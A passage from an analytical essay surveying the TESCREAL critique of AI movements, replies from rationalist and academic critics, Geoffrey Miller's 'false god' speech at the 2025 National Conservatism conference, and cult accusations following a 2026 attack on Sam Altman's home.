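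The same people appear in several of the movements on the list. Nick Bostrom associated with Extropians and co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he estimated that the reachable universe could hold 10⁵⁸ digital people, a number that longtermists later used. Eliezer Yudkowsky was an Extropian before he founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 and LessWrong in 2009.

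The two camps also share funders. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an illustrated guide to the paper, traces more than $1.6 million from the investor Peter Thiel to Yudkowsky's institute. Thiel, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn were early backers of DeepMind. Open Philanthropy, a funder in the EA movement, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Anthropic raised $704 million in its first year, including $500 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies.

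This is good evidence that a small circle of people funded both the groups that warn about AGI and the companies that build it. It is weaker evidence of a shared creed, since a backer may simply want a return. Bankman-Fried's companies, for example, bought a stake in Anthropic rather than donating to a cause.

### The link to eugenics

Eugenicists tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, and from 1909 to 1979 California sterilised people whom officials judged unfit. Gebru and Torres call this the first wave. They say a second wave followed once genetic engineering made altering people within a single generation conceivable, and they count the TESCREAL ideologies as part of it. Transhumanism links the two waves. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the term in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics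 Society two years later.

Gebru and Torres doubt second-wave thinkers' claim to have nothing to do with the old prejudices. They cite 1996 messages in which leading Extropians ranked races by intelligence, as well as support in the community for Charles Murray, who co-wrote *The Bell Curve*. They also quote a former effective altruist who described an internal rating scheme that took points away from candidates with an average IQ.

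Evidence of that sort counts against the people who wrote or did these things, and against any group that tolerated them. The ancestry alone proves much less. Galton and Ronald Fisher, whose theorem Guillaume Verdon uses to defend markets, were both eugenicists who helped found modern statistics. Statisticians still use their methods because the methods work. Showing that AI safety or e/acc is racist requires evidence about what its members believe and do today.

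### A machine with no defined job

Gebru and Torres's most practical objection is that engineers can evaluate a system built for a specific application but cannot properly test an undefined one, such as AGI, for safety. This argument, which appears in the paper's abstract as reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, does not depend on their claims about eugenics or religion.

A simple calculation shows why the defined job matters. Say that a company builds a tool to translate medicine labels, and testers try it on 3,000 labels picked at random from those it will handle. It makes no dangerous errors. If the true error rate were one in 1,000, the chance of such a clean result would be:

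(1 − 1/1,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. But the calculation works only because they drew the labels from the tool's real work. Nobody can draw a random sample from "any task that anyone might set", so a clean result on 3,000 tasks is little evidence of how the tool will handle the next kind of task. In 2022 Meta advertised its Galactica model as able to summarise papers, solve mathematics problems and more. It withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had got the model to write authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects from crushed glass to antisemitism.

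Developers can partly answer this objection by testing a general system for particular dangers, such as helping someone make a weapon, and a hospital can test the system on its own work. These tests can find dangers but can't show that no others exist. Many AI safety advocates say much the same, which makes them natural allies of Gebru on this point. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build well-defined tools instead of general systems, for jobs such as detecting a crop disease.

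### Immortality, paradise and cryonics

Gebru and Torres say the ideologies share four features, one of which is an eschatology in which AGI brings either utopia or apocalypse. They call these outcomes two sides of the same coin, because the people who warn of doom often add that utopia is worth the risk. Torres has since developed the religious side of the argument.

Torres grew up as an evangelical Christian, lost their faith and took up transhumanism, which filled "a religion-shaped hole". They now call themself an "ardent apostate" from the movement. Jack Clark and Robert Geraci could only guess that some technologists had replaced religion with AI, and Torres is at least one confirmed case. This history may make Torres quick to see Christian patterns in other people's beliefs.

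In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, Torres sets out the parallels with religion. The movement promises immortality, a paradise without suffering, and "a heaven in the literal heavens" once people have settled space. The singularity resembles the Rapture, and an AI apocalypse resembles the final judgment. Cryonics, in which a company freezes a dead customer's body in the hope that future doctors can revive it, resembles resurrection.

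The parallels fit committed transhumanists such as Ray Kurzweil very well, but are weaker for someone who merely thinks a powerful AI could go wrong. Doctors also try to postpone death and relieve suffering, and few people call medicine a religion for that reason. Even a perfect fit would be only weak evidence that the forecasts are wrong.

Torres says that AI safety advocates and accelerationists are in a "clash of eschatologies" within this one faith. The humanist chaplain Greg Epstein agrees, and compares their quarrels to "internecine skirmishes" between "sects or denominations". He told Religion News Service that each side is so confident in its view of AI that it thinks the view "justifies almost anything", and that the faith already has more influence than most of the world's religions. The first claim, about conduct, would matter most if he could show it. Influence over a rich industry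 is easier to show, but companies can have that without any faith.

### A dispute over timing

In late 2023, Torres argued in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* that e/acc and EA belong to a single movement. Torres asked readers to imagine a five-foot-square map of ideologies, with e/acc and EA about an inch apart and the field of AI ethics, which studies present harms such as biased algorithms, three feet away. Torres granted that the two camps disagree about how dangerous AGI is and whether governments should regulate it. But both want a vast civilisation spread across space. By 2026 Torres described the difference as mainly one of timing, because many effective altruists think society isn't ready for superintelligence yet and e/acc supporters think it is.

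That is a fair account of the goals, but it makes the disagreement sound smaller than it is. People who share a goal and differ only about when it is safe to pursue it can still be disagreeing about a fatal risk. Verdon puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI at "zero or near zero". Yudkowsky thinks it close to certain if anyone builds AGI soon. Both men hope to see people living among the stars, but that doesn't help a legislator decide whether to permit a training run.

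The shared goal can even be a reason for caution. Suppose, as some longtermists do, that civilisation could last a trillion years. Pausing AI for a century would then cost this share of the future:

100 years ÷ 1,000,000,000,000 years = 1 in 10 billion

By this calculation, the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one chance in ten billion. An accelerationist who cares about the same enormous future must either show that a pause would not lower the risk even that much, or reject this way of counting. Torres rejects it for a good reason, which is that arithmetic that makes a century's delay look trivial can also make the suffering of everyone alive today look trivial.

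### Safety advocates as members of the same faith

Torres's criticism also applies to the AI safety advocates who would like to use this material against accelerationists. Longtermists founded much of the field of AI safety, and Torres presented evidence in Truthdig that longtermists hold many of the views that critics find alarming in e/acc.

| View that critics attack in e/acc | Torres's evidence from the safety side |
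|---|---|
| People should hurry towards AGI | Yudkowsky's institute began with the mission "to accelerate toward artificial intelligence" |
| Humanity need not stay biological | Toby Ord, a co-founder of EA, writes that preserving humanity forever as it is may "squander our legacy" |
| Conscious machines could succeed people | Bostrom counts replacement by machines as a catastrophe if the machines lack consciousness |
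| A bigger civilisation is a better one | William MacAskill, EA's other co-founder, writes that a civilisation "twice as large is twice as good", if its people live well |
| Civilisation should capture ever more energy | Ord extends a scale that ranks civilisations by energy use, up to one that uses the energy of the whole universe |

The second and third rows are the most awkward. It is fair to criticize Verdon directly for his lack of allegiance to biological life, but an advocate who does so should expect someone to ask about Ord and Bostrom. An advocate who disagrees with them can say so and continue the criticism, but one who agrees has to explain why Verdon's version is worse, perhaps because he would take the risk sooner and without asking anyone.

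The first row is less damaging than it looks. *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith* (Shullenberger, 2026), a Washington Post opinion piece, describes Yudkowsky as a "prophet" who as a teenager called the pursuit of superintelligence "the Interim Meaning of Life". That sounds religious, but Yudkowsky later changed his mind about the danger and turned against the project he had founded an institute to pursue. Believers can change faiths too, but a public reversal on the central question is some evidence that argument can change his mind.

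The TESCREAL thesis gives little support to the claim that accelerationists and AI labs, rather than safety advocates, are the real techno-religion. It undermines any reply that excuses safety advocates, because an advocate who cites Torres as an authority on religion is citing someone who also published an article that Reletter lists as "Effective Altruism Is a Dangerous Cult — Here's Why". The thesis does support the argument that the two camps are alike, since both promise paradise and warn of doom, but an advocate who makes that argument must admit that it applies to safety advocates too.

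Other critics have applied the acronym mainly to the safety side. *Whose Safety?* (2026) applies it to the AI safety movement and argues that the humanity it hopes to save leaves out Black and marginalised people. On this account, fear of apocalypse spurs people to build AGI first rather than deterring them. That describes Anthropic's founders better than it does Yudkowsky, who wants nobody to build it. In *The End of the World As We (Don’t) Know It*, Wallens (2026) extends the suspicion to former AI company employees who warn the public, and puts "whistleblowers" in quotation marks.

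Torres's own view of the danger complicates their grouping of both camps into one religion. They told Religion News Service that people would end up "disempowered and eliminated" even if the race to AGI went as well as it could, and they support a moratorium on AI research. Torres disagrees with Yudkowsky on philosophy but nearly agrees with him on what governments should do next.

### Brennan on beliefs and premises

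The fullest reply comes from Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist community, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for the EA-linked magazine Asterisk. Brennan first grants that the concept is useful, because outsiders need somebody to point out what the two camps have in common. A medieval peasant who heard Republicans and Democrats arguing would notice how much they agreed on, such as choosing leaders by vote. Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen likewise both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that our descendants should spread across the stars.

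Brennan complains that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. An effective altruist may accept the arguments about dangerous AI without wanting to live forever or settle space. Torres has replied elsewhere that they never claimed that everyone who identifies with one of the seven letters belongs to the movement, and that some effective altruists don't care about AGI at all. The First Monday paper makes a similar allowance for people who work on AGI. These are real qualifications, but phrases such as "secular religion" make them easy to forget, and critics who borrow the acronym often forget them.

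*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) distinguishes a concept, which is broad and widely shared, from a conception, which is one detailed version of it. For example, nearly everyone accepts the concept of justice, but people disagree about conceptions of it. The ideas that critics attack as TESCREAL belong to one conception of AI safety, in which AGI has a grand place in human history. Someone can reject that conception and still want AI to be safe, as Gebru does.

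Brennan is relaxed about the charge of religion, noting that atheists have looked for purpose in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933. If working together for a better world makes a community a religion, Brennan writes, "I'm all for religion." This answers the functional definition of religion well enough, but not Torres's more specific parallels of immortality and a final judgment, which the manifesto's signers did not promise.

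Torres worries most about what people might do to reach paradise, and asks "what exactly is off the table" in pursuing it. They cite grim thought experiments, including Bostrom's argument that tiny reductions in extinction risk could outweigh the certain deaths of many people. Brennan answers that academic ethics is full of repugnant puzzles and that philosophers treat this kind as a paradox to solve. In practice, Brennan writes, the movement raises money, lobbies governments and gives career advice, as other movements do. Brennan also denies that anyone is reorganising their life around a one-in-a-billion chance. People who worry about AI mostly think the danger is large and near.

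If so, the dispute with Torres is more about facts than philosophy. Brennan cites Ord's estimate that climate change has a one in 1,000 chance of causing human extinction. With eight billion people alive, that is eight million expected deaths, not counting future generations. Longtermists put AI first because they think it is far more likely than climate change to kill everyone, and someone who thinks it is less likely should put climate change first.

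Brennan helps Torres's case by admitting that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in acting on the conclusions of moral philosophy, "and there, of course, comes the danger." They talk of "getting off the crazy train", meaning refusing to follow an argument past some point, but Brennan says that nobody can give a principled reason for stopping at one point rather than another. Bankman-Fried is the obvious case of someone who went too far. Brennan replies that the community universally condemned his fraud. That is to its credit, but it did so after the money was gone.

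Brennan ends the essay by criticizing Torres's call to slow or completely halt technological innovation. Brennan points out that for most of history only half of children lived to 15, while 96% do now, and asks what would happen to premature babies who depend on machines. This is a strong objection to Torres's proposal if Torres means it literally, which Brennan doubts, but it doesn't show whether Torres has described Silicon Valley correctly.

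### How far apart Andreessen and the safety advocates are

Brennan later told Religion News Service that it feels dishonest to lump Andreessen in with the rationalists. Andreessen expects AI "to be transformative the same way the internet was". Many safety advocates expect it either to kill everyone or to take apart the asteroid belt and build a Dyson sphere, a swarm of structures that would capture the Sun's energy, where people could live as "immortal superbeings".

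This fits the gradual gains that Andreessen predicted to Ben Thompson better than it fits the boundless growth in his manifesto. It is also hard to reconcile with Brennan's own essay, in which he says that he and Yudkowsky both expect the future to get very strange soon. Torres writes in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that Andreessen's Twitter profile for a time included the word "TESCREAList", probably to tease his critics.

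Brennan acknowledged some resemblance between the two camps. "The thing Lutherans hate the most is a different kind of Lutheran," Brennan said, adding that many rationalists dislike Andreessen because their views are so close to his.

### Lazar on polemic and history

Seth Lazar, a philosopher of machine intelligence at the Australian National University, objects to the thesis from outside the movement. He told Religion News Service that it is "highly polemical" and ignores other strands in the history of AI. He also said few scholars have engaged with it seriously because Gebru and Torres use social media to attack anyone who disagrees.

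Torres answered that the idea is "relatively new" and that people are using it with "growing frequency". Torres also said that whether it is polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", and that such an outrageous and powerful movement gives people "good reason to be a bit upset". The last point is reasonable, since an angry argument can be correct. But none of these answers addresses the missing history, and the term's growing use doesn't show that it is accurate.

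Gebru and Torres say that these ideologies drive the race to AGI, and they have strong evidence when it comes to the founding of the companies. Sam Altman has written that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. DeepMind's founders approached Thiel after a conference on the singularity. Yet the researchers who launched the field of AI in 1955 already hoped to build machines capable of "the most advanced human thought activities". That was two years before Huxley popularised transhumanism and decades before anyone organised a movement around it. The ideologies may explain who started the race but not why so many others joined it, since governments and ordinary investors have found their own reasons to pay for AI.

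*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, also turns the religious comparison back on Gebru and Torres. It claims that their talk of millenarianism echoes theological arguments from the early and middle twentieth century. The resemblance is plausible, since Karl Löwith's attack on the idea of progress dates from 1949. But it counts against Gebru and Torres no more than the parallels they draw count against other people.

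### Maréchal's appeal to policymakers

Nathalie Maréchal, who works on technology policy, wrote *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* for Tech Policy Press in September 2026. Maréchal (2026) argues that a "cult of AI" now has power and money, and that its stranger beliefs are "too bizarre to be discussed in polite company" in Washington and Brussels. As a result, she says, officials accept the cult's conclusion that AI will change everything and people can only adapt, without examining its origins. She admits that until 2025 she too saw no point in "debating kooks".

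She also reports that colleagues in civil society find the acronym "a turn-off", and offers to drop it. The science writer Adam Becker prefers "the ideology of technological salvation", and the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff calls it "The Mindset". A new name may get people who dislike acronyms to listen, but it doesn't address Brennan's or Lazar's objections, which are about what the name covers.

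The label "cult" has its own problems. Maréchal describes AGI as a class of "sentient, omniscient and omnipotent beings". OpenAI's charter describes it only as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which a system could do without feeling anything. She also counts the belief that AI is extraordinarily transformative among the cult's teachings, alongside uploading minds to the cloud. The two should be judged separately, because researchers can measure how fast AI is improving, and an official who dismissed those measurements along with mind uploading would be badly prepared. Her best point is about adaptation. Even if AI is as powerful as its makers expect, governments can and must still choose what to allow.

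There are a few signs of official interest in these ideas, but little evidence that legislators or regulators have adopted Gebru and Torres's framing. A Lawfare discussion of Becker's book credits the ideas with reshaping policymakers' understanding of national security, but this concerns the influence of the believers, not of their critics. Writers have taken up the framing more readily. Sammons (2026), in *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley’s New Faith*, calls the movement "an ape of Catholicism" in a Catholic magazine, which is probably not an objection Gebru would make. Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, introduces a podcast on which Gebru discusses the "cult-like behavior of tech CEOs" and the environmental cost of data centres.

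The closest thing to a government statement on TESCREAL attacked only effective altruism, one of the seven ideologies. Mathur (2026) reports in *P(doom)*, an article in Imperial College London's student newspaper, that on September 16 an X account linked to the US Department of War posted a picture of President Trump with the words "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country." Mathur uses the post to introduce TESCREAL, but the slogan targets the movement to which many AI safety advocates belong and doesn't mention the accelerationists or the companies.

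## Geoffrey Miller's "false god" speech to national conservatives

In September 2025, a year before that slogan appeared, Geoffrey Miller asked American conservatives to help him stop superintelligence. Miller, a psychologist and professor at the University of New Mexico who had spent years in the effective altruism movement, was speaking at the National Conservatism conference (NatCon) in Washington. *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (Miller, 2025) gives the full text and his account of the event. He thought that safety advocates, most of whom lean left, were ignoring possible allies while Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress.

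Miller writes that about 1,200 people had registered for the conference, including many who worked for the Trump administration. The other speakers included the director of national intelligence and three senators, and priests, ministers and rabbis gave benedictions. Miller spoke in a breakout session rather than to the full conference, according to Brad Littlejohn, a scholar of Christian ethics who wrote about the event in WORLD's *The right’s looming war over AI*.

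### Five things to lose

Miller told his audience that superintelligence was "a false god" and would ruin five things they cared about: survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He compared building it to playing Russian roulette with the whole species, and said the experts were only arguing over whether the revolver held one round or five, which means a chance of extinction between 17% and 83%. He put his own estimate well over 50%. But he had found many people "weirdly unconcerned" about extinction, so he spent most of the talk on what would happen if the companies succeeded and everybody lived.

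Miller warned that superintelligent tutors would let their makers decide what children believe. Marc Andreessen had promised every child a tutor with infinite love, and Miller asked whether such a tutor would teach the Christian faith or the values of the Bay Area. He compared AIs to immigrants who would never assimilate and would take every job. He said families would then live on welfare, which he estimated would cost $20 trillion a year, or nearly $60,000 for each American. He also expected that young people used to an ideal artificial partner would find no human worth marrying. He disclosed that he advises an AI matchmaking company and defended it by saying that its software does one narrow job.

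His remedy was to shut down all development of superintelligence, worldwide. He knew that conservatives would ask about China, and answered that the two countries were "racing off a cliff", so neither would want to cheat on a ban once both understood this. That is true only if both governments think disaster is likely enough. Suppose a government expects its rival to keep to the ban. Let G be what it hopes to gain by secretly building a superintelligence it can control, C what it would lose in a catastrophe, and p the chance of catastrophe. Cheating looks worthwhile when:

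(1 − p) × G > p × C

If the loss would be nine times as large as the gain, a government that puts the chance of the loss below 10% will be tempted to take the risk. Miller did ask for treaties and aggressive enforcement, which such a government would make necessary. But whether superintelligence is a false god has no bearing on whether Beijing would comply with a treaty.

### The sand-god

Miller ended his speech with religion. He said that most American AI developers are liberal atheists with "a god-shaped hole in their souls", which they fill with faith in a coming singularity. In his account, they have created a "trendy millenarian cult" in place of the Judeo-Christian tradition, and its members expect superintelligence to meet all their material, social and spiritual needs. He said they speak of summoning a "sand-god", a name that refers to the sand used to make silicon chips. He called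 this "the ultimate hubris", and imagined the machine repeating God's commandment from Exodus, "Thou shalt have no other gods before me".

Miller neither named nor quoted any believers. "Sand-god" sounds like the half-joking slang common in AI circles, and he attributed the cult to "millions" of people, far more than the leading AI labs employ. Balwit of Anthropic later made an equally sweeping claim, that "nobody thinks they are making something supernatural or divine", but she was at least describing people she had met.

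### Idolatry instead of irrationality

When Andreessen told general readers that AI safety was a cult, he implied that its members believed things without good evidence. That insult means much less to people who value their own religion. A Baptist minister won't think less of engineers for having faith, but he will care what they have faith in. Miller instead complained to his listeners of idolatry, the worship of something else in God's place, which people can commit even if they are rational about what their idol can do.

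An accelerationist can rebut a charge of irrationality by pointing to what AI has achieved, but this doesn't rebut a charge of idolatry, because a more capable machine is only a more tempting idol. The Vatican made this point seven months before Miller spoke, in *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence. Inside the Vatican's *Letter #20, 2025, Monday, February 3* (2025) reproduces the passage on idols. The Vatican calls it idolatry to put a human artifact in God's place, and adds that AI "may prove even more seductive than traditional idols" because it speaks, or seems to, while the idols in the Psalms had mouths but could not speak.

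For a believer, the "false god" charge is a direct criticism that would matter even if every forecast about AI came true. It has no force for someone who doesn't think people owe God worship.

Even believers would find it hard to say who is guilty of idolatry. Balwit's denial doesn't settle the question, because Christians have long used "idol" for more than statues and spirits. Martin Luther taught that whatever a person's heart trusts and depends on is that person's god. By that standard, an engineer who expects AI to solve every human problem may be an idolater, even if he thinks of AI as software. But so may a banker who trusts in money, which makes the charge as broad as a functional definition of religion.

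Idolatry is also a fault in the worshipper, not the machine. A superintelligence that a company built purely for profit would be just as dangerous as one built out of reverence. Littlejohn made a similar distinction in WORLD, writing that people may denounce an ideology or a business model without denouncing the technology. To justify the worldwide ban he wanted, Miller needed the argument about extinction, which he had hurried through.

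### Calling developers apostates

Miller told his listeners to call superintelligence evil, not merely risky, and to treat its developers as traitors to the nation and "apostates to our faith". Calling them apostates makes disagreement over a technology sound like a betrayal, and the word doesn't fit an engineer who grew up without a faith, because an apostate is someone who has left one.

Miller chose this language deliberately. Answering a critic afterwards, he wrote that regulation and treaties would not be enough, and that moral stigma is "the main lever of social power that we have". Shame can change what work people are willing to do, but it works best when it comes from people whose respect they want. Miller had said that AI developers view traditional religion with "bemused contempt". If he is right, few of them will resign because national conservatives think them wicked. They would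 probably care more about the opinion of friends and former colleagues, many of whom belong to the rationalist community.

### The response at the conference

Nguyen's report for The Verge, *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech*, describes a conference deeply suspicious of the tech industry. Nearly half of the panels were explicitly about technology. The crowd burst into applause when Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, said in his closing remarks that he didn't want people in Silicon Valley "making decisions for the American people". Nguyen reports no such response to Miller's talk. "Holy war" is Nguyen's phrase and does not appear in Miller's published text, but it seems a fair description, since Miller talks of apostates.

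The Financial Times also covered the dispute over AI, reporting that Silicon Valley's influence in the White House was alarming populists in the president's base. UnHerd gave a more mixed account, reporting that "both tech critics and evangelists" took the stage. At the panel on AI and the family, its reporter found fairly broad agreement on modest measures, such as phone-free schools and limits on children's use of AI companions.

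A few hours after his talk, Miller took the microphone at another panel and told Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the data company Palantir, that the AI industry had almost nothing in common with national conservatism. He said people in the industry saw humanity as a "bootloader" for superintelligence, meaning a small program whose only job is to start a bigger one. According to Nguyen, Sankar calmly agreed in part, saying that Silicon Valley's secular culture had "filled the God-shaped hole in their heart with this belief towards AGI". He then said that AI need not lead to a transhumanist future, and praised it as a tool for hard-working Americans.

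Sankar had accepted the religious charge against his own industry, but he could attribute the false religion to other companies and go on promoting AI. Nguyen thought that hardly anyone at the conference shared Sankar's optimism, but an executive with a friendlier audience could respond the same way. An argument about extinction or unemployment would have been harder to redirect at other companies.

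Miller judged his talk "pretty successful". He reported good questions, a lot of follow-up from conservative media, and an interview with Joe Allen of *War Room*, Bannon's podcast. This is a speaker's account of his own speech, though the interview is easy to check. It shows that conservatives were interested, but many of them had distrusted the industry for some time:

- Earlier in 2025, religious conservatives and Bannon had joined left-wing Democrats in opposing a moratorium on state AI laws, according to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*.
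- Bannon was already stoking fear of an AI apocalypse in June, as Salon's *Summoning the demon Steve Bannon stokes fear of an AI apocalypse* (2025) reported. Allen told Salon he didn't think Bannon meant all his language about technology billionaires literally.
- Rachel Bovard, a conservative organiser, had opened the conference by declaring that nobody could be both a transhumanist and a conservative.
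- Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who also spoke at NatCon, traced the hostility to a belief, which he thought had long been accurate, that technology companies were colluding to silence conservatives.

Applause would not show that Miller's speech persuaded anyone, because listeners who already wanted to rein in the AI companies could applaud without changing their minds. Nobody appears to have surveyed his audience before and after the speech. The best evidence of persuasion would be a listener who arrived wanting age checks on chatbots and left wanting a worldwide ban, but neither Nguyen nor Miller mentions one.

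Ball worried about the effect on policy. He told Nguyen that people could have a very reasonable discussion about making chatbots safer for children, but not if the real aim was "a sort of religious war against technology and technologists". Ball was one of the few optimists at the conference, so he had reason to dislike its tone. But he was right that religious language makes compromise harder, because few legislators will want to negotiate the strictness of a safety test with people they have called evil.

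### "Rationalists" on the list

Miller described faith in superintelligence as the "common denominator" among technology workers, investors, effective accelerationists and "Rationalists". His inclusion of rationalists surprised his allies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community, wants nobody to build superintelligence, and many rationalists agree with him. Instead of protecting his own side, Miller told an audience with influence over AI policy that some of the technology's most determined opponents belonged to a cult that worships it. Émile Torres also groups accelerationists and rationalists into one faith, calling the same circles a "secular religion" in Religion News Service, but Torres wasn't trying to recruit allies for either camp.

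Kaj Sotala, a commenter on LessWrong, where Miller posted the text, had expected to support it strongly because he thought addressing conservatives in terms of their own values was a laudable goal. But he found that much of the talk was "demonizing anyone associated with building AI", a group that included much of the safety community. He expected sympathetic listeners to discount the views of the people who had done the most work on technical safety and AI governance. A senator's aide who believed Miller might indeed refuse to meet researchers who could explain the danger.

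Miller replied with his case for moral stigma. He added that technical safety work has no chance of slowing AI down and is often "safety-washing", which companies use to look responsible while they push ahead. He thought that much of the rationalist community was naive about this. His reply explains why he would criticise rationalists who work at AI companies, but not why he would name the whole community, including people who had been demanding a halt for years.

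Another commenter asked him why he had used the word in the speech. Miller answered that he considers himself a rationalist in many ways, and that "common denominator" meant only that the groups overlap. He praised rationalists for their central role in analysing the risk, but said that others had joined the companies or come to see humanity as disposable. This description is much fairer than the one in his speech. But "common denominator" normally means something every member of a group shares, and the audience could not have guessed the exceptions. The commenter was still not satisfied, and asked why Miller had stressed this overlap instead of the wish to stop superintelligence, which many rationalists share with conservatives. The commenter suspected that he was showing loyalty to his new allies, or protecting himself in case they attacked him as a rationalist.

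Another reader asked whether Miller really opposed atheism and transhumanism. If not, the reader thought, it was disrespectful and rather manipulative to talk as though he shared the audience's fear of them. Miller replied that he had been an atheist for decades and now called himself an agnostic, because he saw a slight chance that the universe is a simulation with a creator. He had no objection to screening embryos or to modest genetic improvement, but he opposed replacing humanity with machines. He also thought too many atheists in the safety community had been too dismissive of religion to reach religious people.

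Arguing from premises that only the audience holds is not dishonest. John Locke described the practice in 1690 as pressing people with consequences drawn from their own principles. An agnostic can say to Christians, "If you believe the first commandment, you should worry about this." Miller left out that condition when he spoke of apostates to "our faith". He never claimed to be a Christian, and his fear of extinction was plainly sincere, but a listener could easily have misunderstood his religious beliefs.

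Safety advocates also disagreed over whether to seek such allies. Some were content to work with anyone who wanted to stop AGI, whatever their reason, and one compared this to America's wartime alliance with the Soviet Union. Others feared that the new allies would not last, because a company could satisfy many of them by training its AI to hold conservative opinions, without making it any safer. Miller's argument about education is open to this response, since he objected to the values that a superintelligent tutor would teach. His charge of idolatry is less so, because a superintelligence that quoted scripture could still be an idol. One sceptic of the alliance said he would gladly work with the Catholic Church, which he trusted to keep to its principles.

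### Senators, preachers and the pope

Conservative politicians and religious leaders have kept using religious language against AI, but there is no good evidence that any of them took it from Miller. Miller himself quoted Pope Leo XIV in the speech as saying that AI poses "new challenges for the defense of human dignity, justice, and labor". That remark doesn't mention idols, and the Vatican's passage on idolatry dates from the papacy of Leo's predecessor, Francis.

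Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, spoke at the same conference two days after Miller. *ICYMI* (2025), a release from his office, quotes him as saying that people are "creatures—not gods". He argued that "there is only one God" and that Americans therefore allow "no man or class of men" to rule over them. The published excerpts don't mention Miller. Hawley was worried about powerful men who act like gods, whereas Miller was worried about people treating a machine as a god. Hawley's version is more useful in politics, because people with no religion can also object to unaccountable rulers.

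Hawley's proposals were more modest than Miller's. He called for technical standards to protect children and for serious thought about age checks on chatbots. In January, Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026) reported that he was betting that concerns about children's safety, jobs and rising costs would turn Republicans against the big technology companies. That June he told a gala that AI would gather power into very few hands, and called this "the oldest temptation in the human story". But *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala* (2026), another release from his office, records his promise to "bend the arc of this technology" towards the welfare of families and workers, which is a plan to steer AI and does not commit him to shutting it down.

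The closest connection to Miller is Joe Allen, who had interviewed Miller. In March 2026 Allen told several hundred people at First Baptist Dallas, one of the country's largest churches, that the "tech elite" wanted to replace God with the "religion of AI". Gold explains in a CNN report, *This anti-AI evangelist is growing more popular*, that Allen objects to treating AI as a god that knows better than people what is good and true, not to modern technology as such. This is very close to Miller's charge. But Allen had studied religion and science at Boston University and written a book about transhumanism and AI, *Dark Aeon*, before he met Miller at NatCon, so he probably didn't need to learn it from Miller. Even at the church, the Trump supporter Gold quotes was worried about AI replacing jobs.

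The charge of idolatry can also be used against government. In May 2026 a commentator in The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian news site, compared trust in AI to the golden image that King Nebuchadnezzar ordered his subjects to worship in the Book of Daniel. The commentator found fault less with the statue than with "compelled allegiance to centralized earthly authority", and concluded that Christians need not choose between "Silicon Valley oligarchy and federal management". A Christian who reads Daniel this way might see the strict regulation and enforced international treaty that Miller wanted as idolatrous too.

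## Cult charges after the Altman attack and the Coxon resignation in 2026

In April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, and Marc Andreessen blamed an "apocalypse cult". In his 2023 essay he had used the word "cult" mainly to say that AI safety advocates reasoned badly, but now he was blaming them for a crime. In September, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about extinction. One essayist then revisited the cult-like history of the people who warn about AI, while another called the people who build it worshippers of machines.

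### The attack and the court case

*Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, travelled to San Francisco to kill the head of an AI company. On April 10 he allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, then went to OpenAI's headquarters, where he hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. Police say they found him with kerosene, a lighter and a document called "Your Last Warning", which urged people to kill AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses.

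The suspect faces federal charges of attempted destruction of property with explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm. The state charges include attempted murder and carry between 19 years and life in prison (Associated Press, 2026, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*). His public defender called the case "a property crime at best" and said he had been in an acute mental health crisis (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*). A prosecutor complained in court that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report, according to Courthouse News. In June, police were trying to identify a possible co-conspirator, a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*).

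At a hearing on July 8, a judge set the preliminary hearing for August 19, when prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that the defendant's lawyer now spoke of acute psychosis. He had a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, but the defence was not seeking that for now. No court had yet decided whether he did what prosecutors allege, or why.

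### From bad reasoning to guilt

On the day of the attack on Altman, Andreessen wrote on X that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" are morally and legally responsible when their followers turn violent. He added a photograph of Charles Manson, Religion News Service reported.

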